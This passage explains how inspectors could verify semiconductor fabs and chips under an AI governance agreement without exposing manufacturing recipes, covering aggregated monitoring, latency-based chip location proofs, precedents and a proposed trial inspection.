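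Constant monitoring can expose more than a visit because it collects far more data than a visitor could remember. A camera that records when each wafer enters and leaves a scanner would reveal how long the exposure takes, which is related to the recipe. A detailed power record might do the same. The instruments could instead report daily totals, or keep the full record at the fab in a box that opens only with a key from each side. Inspectors would then look at the details only if a total seemed wrong.

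Inspectors could also monitor finished chips instead of the fab. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that prove roughly where they are by responding to servers in known locations. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light. Inspectors wouldn't have to enter a fab, and the owner would reveal only the chip's general location. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, and the method can't find chips that a fab secretly made without the feature.

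Scher and Thiergart say that greater physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. That may be acceptable at a data centre, but at a fab it would mean sending inspectors closer to the recipe because the instruments meant to keep them away didn't work yet.

### Which measures have fabs already tried?

Fabs already use several of the simpler measures. Everyone in a cleanroom wears a special suit, because dust can ruin chips. Chipmakers commonly restrict phones and keep visitors to certain areas, and their software tracks wafers through production. This shows that fabs can work normally under such rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules would stop a trained spy, or that a fab with something to hide would keep accurate wafer records.

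Serial-number checks also have a precedent in US end-use checks on equipment exported to China, but those end-use checks cover only equipment the US government already knows about.

The evidence for seals, jointly controlled cameras and information barriers comes mostly from nuclear sites and laboratories. For fabs, these measures and independent wafer counters are best treated as proposals, although chipmakers may have tried some of them privately. Scher and Thiergart, whose report covers AI more broadly, say the vast majority of the verification methods in it need years of research before anyone could use them.

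A trial at an older fab could answer some of these questions without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The host would secretly alter two scanners, and one of the inspectors would be a process engineer told to learn as much of the recipe as possible. Afterwards, the organisers would compare what the inspectors found with what the engineer could write down from memory. They could then repeat the visit with fewer covers to see how much each had protected.
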